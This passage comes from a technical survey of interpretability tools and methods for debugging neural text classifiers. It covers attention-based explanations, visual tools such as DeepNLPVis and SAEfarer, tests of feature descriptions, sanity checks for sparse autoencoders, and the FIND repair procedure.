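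This study did not fine-tune BERT for classification. For the film review, one could replace the grammatical annotations with class labels and search for "winner". If the 50 nearest tokens came almost entirely from positive reviews, the word's vector would probably encode sentiment by that layer. However, exBERT leaves the special classification token out of its corpus because the token has no human-readable meaning. It therefore cannot find texts with a similar final vector for that token, which is the only input to a BERT classifier's final layer.

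### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Hoover and colleagues warn against relying on attention alone, citing a dispute that began earlier in 2019. An attention display might highlight "award" in the misclassified review, but that word may not be the reason for the label.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, which passes on a weighted average of the hidden states:

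$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\mathbf{y}_t$$

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights αₜ, which add up to one, with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on how much the output changes without the word. The weights did not agree consistently with either. They then shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, which they often found. They argued that attention can hardly explain a prediction if the network would have made the same one while attending to other words.

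In a bidirectional LSTM, for example, each hidden state contains information from neighbouring words, so two adjacent words might have similar states, such as (1.0, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3). Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the weighted average (0.99, 0.21), and swapping the weights gives (0.91, 0.29). The final layer receives nearly the same vector, but a display of the weights would highlight a different word.

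Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the first test's assumption that a valid explanation must agree with other measures, and to the second test's assumption that it must be the only one possible. They also pointed out that a network learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so changing the attention weights afterwards, one text at a time, is weak evidence of whether a network would learn such weights. They therefore trained whole adversarial networks to make the same predictions with different attention. The ordinary attention weights had captured something real about which words matter, because they were more useful than the adversarial ones when transferred to a simpler model that processes each word separately.

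*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the adversarial training, which produced different attention for text classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may matter more in the last two tasks because the network has to find particular words. For text classifiers, the result supports Jain and Wallace's concern.

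There is even less reason to trust the attention weights of a single head in BERT, because the head is one of many and its output depends on the tokens' vectors as well as the weights. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 1. *VisBERT* (van Aken and Löser, 2020) avoids this problem by displaying how the tokens' vectors change from layer to layer instead of the attention weights, although it is for question answering. Attention displays are still useful for suggesting words to delete or replace, as long as one then checks whether the label changes.

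### Tracing words through the layers

DeepNLPVis, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, measures the effect of each word without using attention. It works on convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, so a user can compare different classifiers on the same text. The tool adds random noise ε to a word's vector **h**ᵢ at one layer, runs the rest of the network, and records the average change in the score:

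$$\Delta s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(\mathbf{h}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon})\right] - s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here φ is the rest of the network, s is the original score and σₛ is the score's standard deviation. A large change means the layer's vector for this word still affects the prediction. If noise on "award" lowers the score for "positive", the word was evidence for "positive".

The score always compares two classes that the user selects. If a news classifier gives business a probability of 0.3, technology 0.6 and everything else 0.1, the score for business against technology is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33. The tool displays all training texts by this score, ranks words by their importance, and draws each word of a selected text as a line through the layers. The line is thicker where the word matters more, and its colour shows which class the word supports.

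In the first case study, an expert examined a BERT classifier trained on film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. One sentence said that if a sappy script was the best a contest received, the rejected scripts must have been terrible. BERT's vectors for "was the best the contest received" counted as positive at layer 6 and as negative at layer 7, after receiving information from "if". An LSTM also labelled the sentence correctly, but relied more on strong words like "bad".

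The expert then looked at the words that mattered most in misclassified sentences. "Dvd" was strongly negative in every layer and occurred in 39 negative and 14 positive training sentences. "Superficial" changed from negative to positive in the last layer. The training data contained both "a superficial way", labelled positive, and "the superficial way", labelled negative. The expert deleted "dvd" and "subconscious" from the data and corrected the labels for "superficial" and "attal". After retraining, BERT correctly labelled eight previously misclassified sentences.

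Next, the expert added a small trainable module to the last four layers, because words like "love" seemed to have too little influence. Accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%. A second expert raised the LSTM's accuracy from 88.53% to 89.33% by training it to imitate BERT. Li and colleagues call these test accuracies, but all four figures match a whole number of correct answers out of the 872 validation sentences, and none does out of the 1,821 test sentences. The two improvements therefore seem to be only six and seven more sentences classified correctly. Li and colleagues also don't report a separate accuracy for the corrected data, so the eight sentences are the only evidence that finding "dvd" and "superficial" helped.

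The second case study used BERT on AG News. The classifier labelled 8.9% of business articles as science and technology, and the words that mattered most in them included "google", "hp" and "antitrust". One article was about Google's public offering and its founders' interview with *Playboy*. "Google" counted as a technology word throughout the layers and determined the label. The expert found this cause but did not try to fix it.

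For the film review, DeepNLPVis could show whether the classifier treats "academy award winner" as praise from the start or only after combining it with information from other words. But the tool draws a line for every word, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the display becomes cluttered when a text has hundreds of words. Their default threshold for calling a word relevant suits texts of under 300 characters, much shorter than a typical IMDB review.

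### Checking a word across the dataset

We cannot learn from a single review whether the classifier generally treats an actor's name as praise. Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models*, plot a word's importance in every text that contains it, next to a list of its contexts. They examined a convolutional classifier of film reviews this way, which was 94% accurate on reviews that contained words related to gender. The plot showed that "women" usually counted as negative, even in neutral or positive contexts. When they replaced "people" with "women" in a neutral sentence about a film, the label changed from positive to negative. One sentence is weak evidence, but the same test would be easy to repeat with the actor's name in many reviews.

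Comparing classes in pairs, as DeepNLPVis does, is impractical for classifiers with many labels, since 77 labels make 2,926 pairs. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) instead places all the texts on one map according to the model's vectors and labels each region with words that occur mostly there. On requests to a bank, the map and a list of common confusions helped show that the word "card" led the model to confuse requests for a spare card with questions about topping up an account by card.

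### Ranking sparse features by error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has thousands of features, too many to read one by one. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool to help people decide which features to look at. The user supplies a classifier, an SAE trained on one of its layers, and a set of labelled texts. The paper's example uses a BERT classifier for AG News and an SAE with 6,144 features.

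SAEfarer ranks the features using *confusion matrices*, tables that count how many texts of each true class received each label. It makes a separate matrix for every feature, using only the texts in which at least one token activates it. The user then chooses a predicted label and a true label, and the tool ranks the features by

$$\frac{\text{texts that activate the feature and have this pair of labels}}{\text{all texts that activate the feature}}$$

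If a feature is active in 200 articles, and 50 of them are technology articles that the classifier labelled as business, the feature scores 25% for this error. Instead of a particular class, the user can choose "any", which allows every class, or "different", which allows every class except the one chosen for the other label:

| Predicted label | True label | What the ranking finds |
|---|---|---|
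| Business | Technology | Features that accompany this particular error |
| Sports | Any | Features that accompany the label "sports", right or wrong |
| Business | Different | Features that accompany wrong "business" labels |
| Any | Different | Features that accompany errors of any kind |

A feature that is active in only two articles scores 100% if both are errors, so a high rank can be due to chance. The table also shows how often each feature is active, which helps users spot such cases.

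Selecting a feature in SAEfarer opens a page with the passages that activate it most, its confusion matrix, and a box where the user can type a new text to see whether the feature responds. The page also plots the classifier's average probability for each class, with texts binned by the feature's highest activation in each text. For one feature that responded to sports statistics, the average probability of "sports" was high in every bin. If it had risen only at high activations, the weak activations would probably have been responses to something else.

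Features often respond to different things when they are weakly active than when they are strongly active. At its strongest, one feature responded to nuclear weapons, but at lower values it seemed to respond to international conflict in general. Another responded to the space shuttle, and more weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story about something else. The rankings count a text the same whether a feature is barely or strongly active in it. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest adding rankings that give strong activations more weight.

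To examine the film review with SAEfarer, the user would first need an SAE for the film classifier. The user could then choose "positive" as the predicted label and "negative" as the true one, and look for features about awards, actors or comparisons with other films. But SAEfarer cannot list the features that are active in the review, so the user would have to paste the text into the test box of one feature after another.

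Most of the people who tried the tool noticed this gap. Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five PhD students who worked on interpretability and already knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice, each student explored the AG News classifier for 30 minutes, filled in a standard usability questionnaire and gave an interview. The questionnaire scores were 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75 out of 100, averaging 79, which counts as "good".

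The students found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles instead of short passages. Without the full text, they often could not tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. A feature also sometimes responded differently when someone copied a passage into the test box, because its activation had depended on words outside the passage. Some students doubted the quality of the SAEs, and one said this would limit the tool. Kerrigan and colleagues agree that they could tune the SAE better and that the analysis should ignore the padding tokens that fill up short texts.

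They warn above all that the rankings show correlation, not cause. A feature for quarterly profits might accompany wrong "business" labels because technology articles that mention profits resemble business news in many other ways, so disabling the feature might not change any labels. A high rank therefore justifies testing a feature but doesn't yet justify removing it.

### Evaluation and availability

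| Tool | What goes in | How much it can show | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Hidden states and predictions | The whole state as one point; 100 units in the IMDB example | Examples chosen by its developers |
| Sawatzky and colleagues | Hidden vectors and the correct outputs | 17 vectors per word, but no single units | One case study and the accuracy of the added classifiers |
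| LSTMVis | Activations after every word | Hard to read above 500 units | Use cases, web traffic and user comments |
| RNNVis | A recurrent network and texts | 2,000 units in up to 20 groups | Two case studies and four expert interviews |
| exBERT | A transformer and an annotated corpus | One layer at a time, with 50 matches | One case study without users |
| DeepNLPVis | A classifier and its training texts | Words and layers, for two classes at a time | Case studies with two experts and five interviews |
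| SAEfarer | A classifier, an SAE and labelled texts | 6,144 features in a ranked table | Questionnaire and interviews with five students |

None of these evaluations compared how many bugs people find with and without a tool. Researchers could do this by training classifiers with known faults and giving the tool to only some participants. The case studies of RNNVis and DeepNLPVis come closest, because experts found problems in the data and accuracy improved after changes to the data or the model. In a collaboration on DNA sequences, LSTMVis also exposed faults in a network, including a layer that used very few of its units. But these are successes the developers chose to report, and they don't show how often users find nothing or follow a false lead.

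The interviews and questionnaires mostly collected opinions, but Ming and colleagues also ran a small test. They asked four experts to explore two GRUs in RNNVis and guess which was more accurate. All four were right, although this would happen by chance one time in 16. Battogtokh and colleagues' experts gave average ratings of 4.8 to 5 out of 5, but several had helped to shape the tool or worked with someone who had.

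LSTMVis, exBERT, SAEfarer and the 2021 hidden-state tool have published code, and DeepNLPVis had an online demo. LSTMVis attracted the most documented interest, and other programmers copied its code over 95 times in the first 300 days. Published code can still stop working when nobody maintains it. RNNVis, for example, uses a 2017 version of TensorFlow that predates a major change to the library. Before preparing data for one of the older tools, it is worth checking when its code last changed and whether its own example still runs. SAEfarer is the newest tool and runs inside a Jupyter notebook, so it is probably the easiest to start with for a transformer. LSTMVis has an advantage for LSTMs because it reads exported activations, so the classifier itself does not need to run on old software.

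## Checking that a description of a feature is true

A description such as "responds to praise for food" is a guess from a limited number of texts, whether it comes from a word cloud, a list of top passages or an interactive tool. One should check the description before disabling a feature because of it. The easiest test is whether it predicts the feature's activation on new texts. A harder test is whether it holds on a different dataset and at moderate activations, and a still harder one is whether it predicts how the output changes when someone disables the feature. The hardest test is to use the description to write a new text that the classifier gets wrong.

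### Predicting activations on new texts

For the first test, one takes texts that played no part in producing the description, marks those that fit it, and compares the marks with the feature's activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that the result depends heavily on how one makes this comparison. Let N be the set of inputs that activate the feature and D the set of inputs that fit the description. Three common measures are

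$$\text{recall} = \frac{|N\cap D|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|N\cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|N\cap D|}{|N\cup D|}$$

where IoU stands for intersection over union. Their example is a unit that activates on pictures of pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
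| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Consider a feature that activates on text about pets. Checking only whether its top passages fit a description measures recall, the share of activating passages that the description covers. Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, because both cover all of those passages. Precision is the share of passages fitting the description that activate the feature, so it gives "dog" a perfect score despite missing other pets.

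Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct descriptions worse in two ways. They randomly removed half of the inputs matching a description, which makes it too narrow, or added random inputs until twice as many matched, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so consistently: IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Plain accuracy failed because most inputs neither activate a typical feature nor fit its description, so if a feature is active on 1% of texts, even a description that fits nothing is 99% accurate.

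Correlation did best on units whose function the researchers already knew, but only with randomly chosen inputs. When half the inputs came from the top of the activation range, as in several well-known studies of language models, correlation often failed to detect descriptions that were too broad.

A random sample of texts may contain none that activate a rare feature. One can then choose equal numbers of active and inactive texts, as long as one corrects for their true frequencies afterwards. Suppose a description fits 45 of 50 active texts and 5 of 50 inactive ones, a precision of 90% in this sample. If the feature is active on only 1% of all texts, then among 10,000 texts the description would fit 90 of the 100 active ones and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so its true precision is about 8%.

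### Other datasets and middling activations

A description can pass this test and still hold only for one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for concepts in BERT's units using sentences from several datasets. Within one dataset, a unit could seem to encode a single, simple concept, but the concepts it seemed to encode in different datasets were unrelated.

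The same happened with linear combinations of units. A clear pattern in the sentences that activate a unit is therefore poor evidence of what the unit encodes in general, which may be far more complex.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the narrowness of common datasets. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences that lie farthest along any direction tend to have something in common. For example, football reports might have values around 3 along some direction, election reports around 1, dessert recipes around 2.5 and soup recipes around 0. That direction would seem to detect football on a news dataset and desserts on a recipe dataset.

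For a classifier, the most useful second dataset is a sample of the texts it will receive in use. A description that holds only for restaurant reviews may be good enough if the classifier never receives anything else. Another useful check is to mix the top texts for a few random directions with those for real features and describe them all without knowing which is which. If the random directions are just as easy to describe, a plausible description is no evidence that a feature is special.

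To check mid-range activations, one can sort the texts by activation, divide them into five equal groups, and read a random sample from each. The share of texts that fit the description should rise with activation. If it is high only in the top group, the feature probably responds to something broader than the description, as the nuclear weapons feature in SAEfarer did, or to several things.

Medium activations can matter more to a classifier than high ones because they are more common. If a feature has a value of 5 in 10 texts and a value of 1 in 1,000 other texts, the weaker activations add up to 20 times as much as the stronger ones.

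### Disabling the feature

A feature can have a correct description and still hardly affect the label. If the feature feeds directly into the final layer, its effect can be calculated without an experiment. With two classes, disabling the feature lowers the log-odds of the positive class by its activation times the difference between its positive-class and negative-class weights. This gives the size of the change for any text, so the description only has to predict which texts will be affected. If a feature supposedly detects praise for food, disabling it should mainly affect reviews that praise food.

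To check a description of a feature in an earlier layer, one has to disable the feature and run the rest of the network. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this with sparse features in two language models. From the weights alone, they predicted which output token each feature should affect most. They then set the feature to zero on the text that activated it most and measured how much that token's score changed. For comparison, they disabled another feature from the same layer that was active at the same position, had a similar size and had no clear link to particular tokens.

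The first feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Its median effect on the score was 0.8 to 7.1, and the comparison feature's was 0.02 to 0.13. These results are for each feature's most favourable text, so they provide little evidence about its effect at ordinary activations.

The same test works on a classifier, with labels instead of tokens. Researchers write down which label should lose support and on which texts, then disable the feature. They also disable another feature with a contribution of similar size for comparison, because a large change could otherwise mean only that the classifier is sensitive to any disturbance of the layer.

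### The FIND experiment on LSTMs

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested a whole set of word clouds at once by disabling features. They reasoned that if people can recognise good features from the clouds, disabling the features people rate highest should reduce the classifier's performance the most.

They trained convolutional networks and bidirectional LSTMs, each with 30 features, to classify Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative and to sort Amazon product reviews into four categories. They used only 500 training reviews for Yelp and 100 for Amazon so that some features would be useful and others would reflect accidents of the data. For each task and type of network, they trained three networks from different random seeds.

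Ten crowd workers judged each word cloud. On Yelp, they chose one of five answers, from mostly positive to mostly negative, and the feature scored between −2 and 2 depending on how well the answer matched its weights in the final layer. Each LSTM feature had two clouds, and its score was the sum of their scores. The cloud of words that lower the feature's value scored well if the words suggested the opposite class. On Amazon, workers chose a product category or "none", and a feature scored higher if its weight for the chosen category was high compared with its weights for the others.

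The ten features with the highest average scores formed rank A, the next ten rank B and the last ten rank C. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled one or two ranks at a time. FIND then retrains only the final layer on the original data. The table gives the average macro F1 over the three networks, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Disabled | Yelp, convolutional | Yelp, LSTM | Amazon, convolutional | Amazon, LSTM |
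|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.732 (0.04) | 0.799 (0.01) | 0.829 (0.00) | 0.820 (0.01) |
| A | 0.676 (0.04) | 0.798 (0.00) | 0.744 (0.02) | 0.796 (0.01) |
| B | 0.710 (0.06) | 0.785 (0.01) | 0.785 (0.02) | 0.801 (0.01) |
| C | 0.743 (0.04) | 0.793 (0.00) | 0.821 (0.00) | 0.817 (0.02) |
| A and B | 0.599 (0.04) | 0.763 (0.02) | 0.556 (0.05) | 0.734 (0.02) |
| A and C | 0.678 (0.03) | 0.787 (0.00) | 0.669 (0.01) | 0.754 (0.04) |
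| B and C | 0.705 (0.06) | 0.769 (0.01) | 0.754 (0.04) | 0.752 (0.03) |

The convolutional networks behaved as expected on both tasks. Disabling A lowered the score most, and disabling B lowered it less. Disabling C lowered it only a little on Amazon and raised it slightly on Yelp.

The LSTMs on Yelp did not follow this order. Disabling the supposedly best features caused a loss of only 0.001, compared with 0.014 for B and 0.006 for C. On Amazon, the LSTMs did follow it, with losses of 0.024, 0.019 and 0.003. The case against LSTM word clouds therefore comes mainly from the Yelp results.

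The last three rows show how well a network does with only one rank left. The convolutional networks did best with A alone. The LSTMs did better with B alone (0.787) than with A alone (0.769) on Yelp, and practically the same with either on Amazon. C alone was the worst in all four columns, so the LSTM clouds may contain some information about which features are least useful.

### Poor clouds, redundant units or noise

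Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that their word clouds may not describe LSTM features accurately. This is plausible because the clouds show each word without its context, but at least two other explanations also fit the Yelp results.

Even with 20 of their 30 features disabled, the LSTMs lost much less performance than the convolutional networks, and the researchers conclude that the LSTM features contain a lot of redundant information. The features were less redundant on Amazon, where the LSTMs' largest loss was more than twice as large as on Yelp.

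Redundant features can produce the wrong order even if every description is right. Suppose all ten features in rank A detect praise for food, and one feature in rank B does too. Disabling A then barely lowers performance, because the retrained final layer can give more weight to the feature in B. If B also contains the only feature that detects complaints about service, disabling B lowers performance more.

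The other explanation is noise. If two averages over three runs have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of their difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}$$

For the LSTMs on Yelp, the difference between disabling A and disabling B is 0.013, with a standard error of about 0.006. A difference of two standard errors is weak evidence with only three runs. For the convolutional networks on Yelp, the difference is 0.034 and the standard error is 0.042, so there is even less support for their order, which is correct, than for the LSTMs' order, which is wrong. On Amazon, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors for the convolutional networks and less than one for the LSTMs.

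This calculation is probably too pessimistic because it treats the runs as unrelated. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared versions of the same three networks, so much of the variation between networks should cancel out. The published averages and standard deviations don't show how much.

Another problem, for both types of network, is that the score depends on whether a feature's word cloud suggests the right class, not on how large the feature's effect is. A feature with a clear word cloud and a tiny weight could be in rank A, even though disabling it would change almost nothing.

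Someone who repeats the experiment can separate these causes. They can test the word clouds alone by checking whether the clouds predict the activations of individual features on new texts, since redundancy cannot affect that result. Measuring the change in log-odds before retraining the final layer prevents other features from compensating for the disabled ones. Disabling ten random features shows how much damage to expect from disabling any ten. With ten or more networks, they can also check whether the difference between disabling A and disabling B within each network usually has the same sign.

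### Finding all the units that encode a pattern

Redundancy also means that finding one unit for a bad pattern is not enough. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for ranking a layer's units by how strongly they encode a given concept, such as "noun", using BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLM-R.

The usual way to evaluate such a ranking is to train a small classifier on the selected units and measure how well it recognises the concept. Fan and colleagues found this misleading. On average over BERT's layers, a classifier trained on the best method's top 30 units recognised parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but one trained on 30 random units reached 81%. With 100 units, the figures were 98% and 92%. The information is spread so widely that almost any large enough selection gives high accuracy, and the small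 classifier can also learn the task itself.

Fan and colleagues therefore measured how far the methods agreed with each other. The method that agreed most with the rest is also the simplest. It scores unit i for a concept C by the difference between two averages:

$$R_i(C) = \text{average activation on words in } C \;-\; \text{average activation on all other words}$$

On BERT, the method's top units overlapped by up to 66% with those of a linear classifier with an L1 penalty and an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over similar units. Randomly selected units overlapped with the methods' choices by less than 3%.

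Several methods can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that they chose the right units. Some of the six are also close variants of each other, which inflates their agreement. Fan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also found that the methods using an L1 penalty agreed less with the others in BERT's last layer than in its middle layers, probably because many units in the last layer are highly correlated. A classifier's final features come from the last layer, although these models had not been fine-tuned for classification.

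To find the units that encode "she", for example, one could rank them separately by the difference between their average activations with and without the word, and by their weights in a linear classifier with an L1 penalty. For LSTM units, the absolute difference makes sense, since their activations can also fall in response to a word. One would then disable all the units that both methods select together, and compare the effect with that of disabling the same number of random units.

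### Writing a text that makes the classifier fail

If a description is right and the feature affects the output, one should be able to write a text that exploits the feature. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this with a classifier that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it, or does neither. A bidirectional LSTM turns both sentences into vectors, and two layers, each with 1,024 ReLU units, then combine the vectors. Mu and Andreas described the units in the second layer, just before the output.

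Their descriptions are logical formulas built from conditions such as "the second sentence contains 'sitting'" or "the two sentences share more than 75% of their words". A beam search combines these conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and keeps the ten formulas that best match, by IoU, the sentence pairs that activate the unit. Another operator replaces a word with its five nearest neighbours in a standard set of word vectors, so a formula can cover words with similar meanings.

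Many of the formulas revealed crude rules. Unit 15, for example, responded to "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" in the second sentence. Its weight is 0.086 for contradiction and −0.083 for entailment, the label for a sentence that follows from the first. In one pair, its activation was 30.68, which shifts the log-odds by

$$(0.086 + 0.083) \times 30.68 \approx 5.2$$

towards contradiction. This multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 180.

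Mu and Andreas then wrote sentence pairs that should deceive the classifier:

| Unit and its pattern | Change | Correct label after the change | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39: "nobody" in the second sentence | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | Neither | Contradiction |
| 133: words related to "couch" in the second sentence | "near a couch" added to a sentence about women at a table | Neither | Contradiction |
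| 15: "sitting" only in the second sentence | First sentence no longer says that the woman is reaching into a golf hole | Neither | Contradiction |

Before the change, the classifier correctly labelled the first two pairs as entailment. It also correctly labelled the third as contradiction, but it kept that label after the evidence for it was gone.

Mu and Andreas predicted specific mistakes from the descriptions, which is stronger evidence than a good match on existing data. But they chose the examples and don't report how many attempts failed. The examples also show more about the words than about the units, because "nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction in the training data and many units may have learned the same rule. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof, and against assuming that a bias is absent because it appears in none of them.

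A practitioner can make the test stricter by writing pairs of matched texts. If "near a window" also makes the classifier predict a contradiction, the problem is not specific to words like "couch". The practitioner can then disable the unit and rerun the same texts. If the mistakes remain, the classifier has the bad pattern, but other units can also produce it. Twenty pairs written before looking at any predictions would give a rough success rate.

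The study also shows that a high IoU can be misleading. The formula for unit 473 had an IoU of 0.586, higher than those of the readable units above. It requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, which is true of almost every pair. A description that fits every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs that activate the unit, so it would score 0.59 for a unit that is active on 59% of pairs. One should subtract this baseline from the score or at least report it. Longer formulas also score higher simply because they have more parts to fit to the data, and Mu and Andreas searched for and scored the formulas on the same 10,000 pairs.

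In this network, the better a unit's formula matched its activations, the less accurate the classifier was when the unit was active (correlation −0.60). Deciding whether one sentence follows from another usually takes more than a simple word rule, so units that such rules describe well are likely to be shortcuts and are good places to start debugging.

### Comparing sparse features with random ones

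Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features usually have automatically generated descriptions and high scores. Several studies have examined whether a method that learned nothing would score as well.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. A language model described each sparse feature, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new texts. Its scores were often similar for random and trained models, especially large ones. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a different random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

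The random models still received ordinary text and gave each word a consistent vector, so an SAE could find features for particular words. Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating which share pᵥ of a feature's activation fell on each token v:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

This entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens. It was generally lower in random models than in trained models, where it rose from layer to layer.

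One could train a second SAE on a copy of the classifier with random weights and compare the two SAEs' description scores and entropies. A single-word feature may still be useful, since the word may be one the classifier should ignore. But a good description of the feature doesn't show that the classifier learned to use that word, so the disabling test is still necessary.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they froze the features' decoder directions at random values. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, they let the decoder directions change as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

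The third version nearly matched a normal SAE. Its average description score was 0.88, compared with the normal SAE's 0.90, and it did at least as well when the researchers edited facts by changing sparse features. However, it isn't really random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any other direction, which leaves considerable room for learning.

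The strictly random versions did worse on some tests. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the features had description scores above 0.7. On fact editing, both versions scored around 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal SAE. But they did surprisingly well at finding a single feature that detects a concept such as a profession or a news topic. In one comparison, a fixed decoder gave 70% accuracy, the same as the normal SAE, and a fixed encoder gave 65%. With 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Anyone who searches a large dictionary for a feature that detects "she" should therefore run the same search on a random dictionary, and test the best feature on texts not used in the search.

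Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The features they missed were the rare ones, which matters for debugging because a bad pattern may be rare. The researchers say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not judging the method itself.

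A stricter test can separate sparse features from random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, scored each feature on passages written to match a different feature's name. A feature with a specific meaning should stay inactive on these passages. Sparse features responded to them in 2 to 4% of cases, while ordinary units and random directions did so in 36 to 66%. Part of this gap is due to sparsity, because a random direction has a positive activation on about half of all tokens. A fairer comparison would set a threshold for the random directions so that they activate as rarely as the sparse features. The test is easy to run on any set of described features by swapping their descriptions.

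Tests that disable sparse features also need to be repeated. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined two standard ones. The first trains a probe on misleading data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after disabling the features linked to gender. The second measures whether disabling a class's features damages the probe for that class more than other probes. With 500 features disabled, both tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. Ye and colleagues used a test of the first kind to compare sparse features with neurons, so the large advantage they found for sparse features is less convincing than it looks.

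Chanin also ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two single runs have to differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the scores for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. When the second test disabled 50 features, the necessary difference was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. The most reliable test Chanin examined trained probes on 113 datasets instead of disabling features. The two tests that disabled features used only two datasets each. Someone testing a few features in a classifier can similarly repeat each test with several seeds and on many different texts, and report the spread of the scores along with the average.

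## Repairing a classifier by disabling features

FIND repairs a classifier by changing only its final layer. It needs the trained network, the original training data and people's judgements of the features, but no labels for the pattern causing the problem.

### The FIND procedure

The repair has five steps:

1. Several people look at each feature's word cloud and choose the class it suggests, or answer that it could be either.
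2. The debugger compares the majority's answer with the class that the feature supports according to W.
3. If the two differ, the debugger disables the feature.
4. The debugger freezes the part of the network that computes the features.
5. The debugger retrains the final layer on the original training data.

To disable features, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues multiply W entry by entry with a mask Q of the same size:

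$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Every entry of Q starts at 1. Setting column i to zero disconnects feature i from every class. Q stays fixed during retraining, so the final layer cannot switch the feature back on. The features do not change either, so their descriptions still apply.

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a biography describes a nurse or a surgeon, and the subject is a male nurse. One feature responds to gender words such as "he" and has an activation of 2.0. Another responds to job words such as "triage" and has an activation of 1.0. The weight for "nurse" minus the weight for "surgeon" is −0.8 for the gender feature and 1.0 for the job feature. If the constants are zero, the log-odds of "nurse" are

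$$2.0 \times (-0.8) + 1.0 \times 1.0 = -0.6$$

The correct class therefore gets a probability of σ(−0.6) = 0.35, and the classifier predicts "surgeon". Disabling the gender feature raises the log-odds of the correct class to 1.0 and its probability to 0.73.

Retraining is useful because the network learned its final weights while the disabled features were still available, and the remaining features may need larger weights to make up for their loss. But the training data are as biased as before, so retraining can also give more weight to any other feature that carries the bad pattern.

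### Results on convolutional networks

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried repairs only on convolutional networks. They used the same set-up as in their test of the word clouds, with 30 features per network, three networks per task and ten crowd workers per cloud.

Two of the tasks involved gender bias. One was to sort biographies into surgeons and nurses, and the other was to detect abusive tweets in a dataset where texts about women are usually labelled abusive. The researchers measured bias by the *false positive equality difference* (FPED):

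$$\mathrm{FPED} = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{\text{male},\,\text{female}\}} \left|\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t\right|$$

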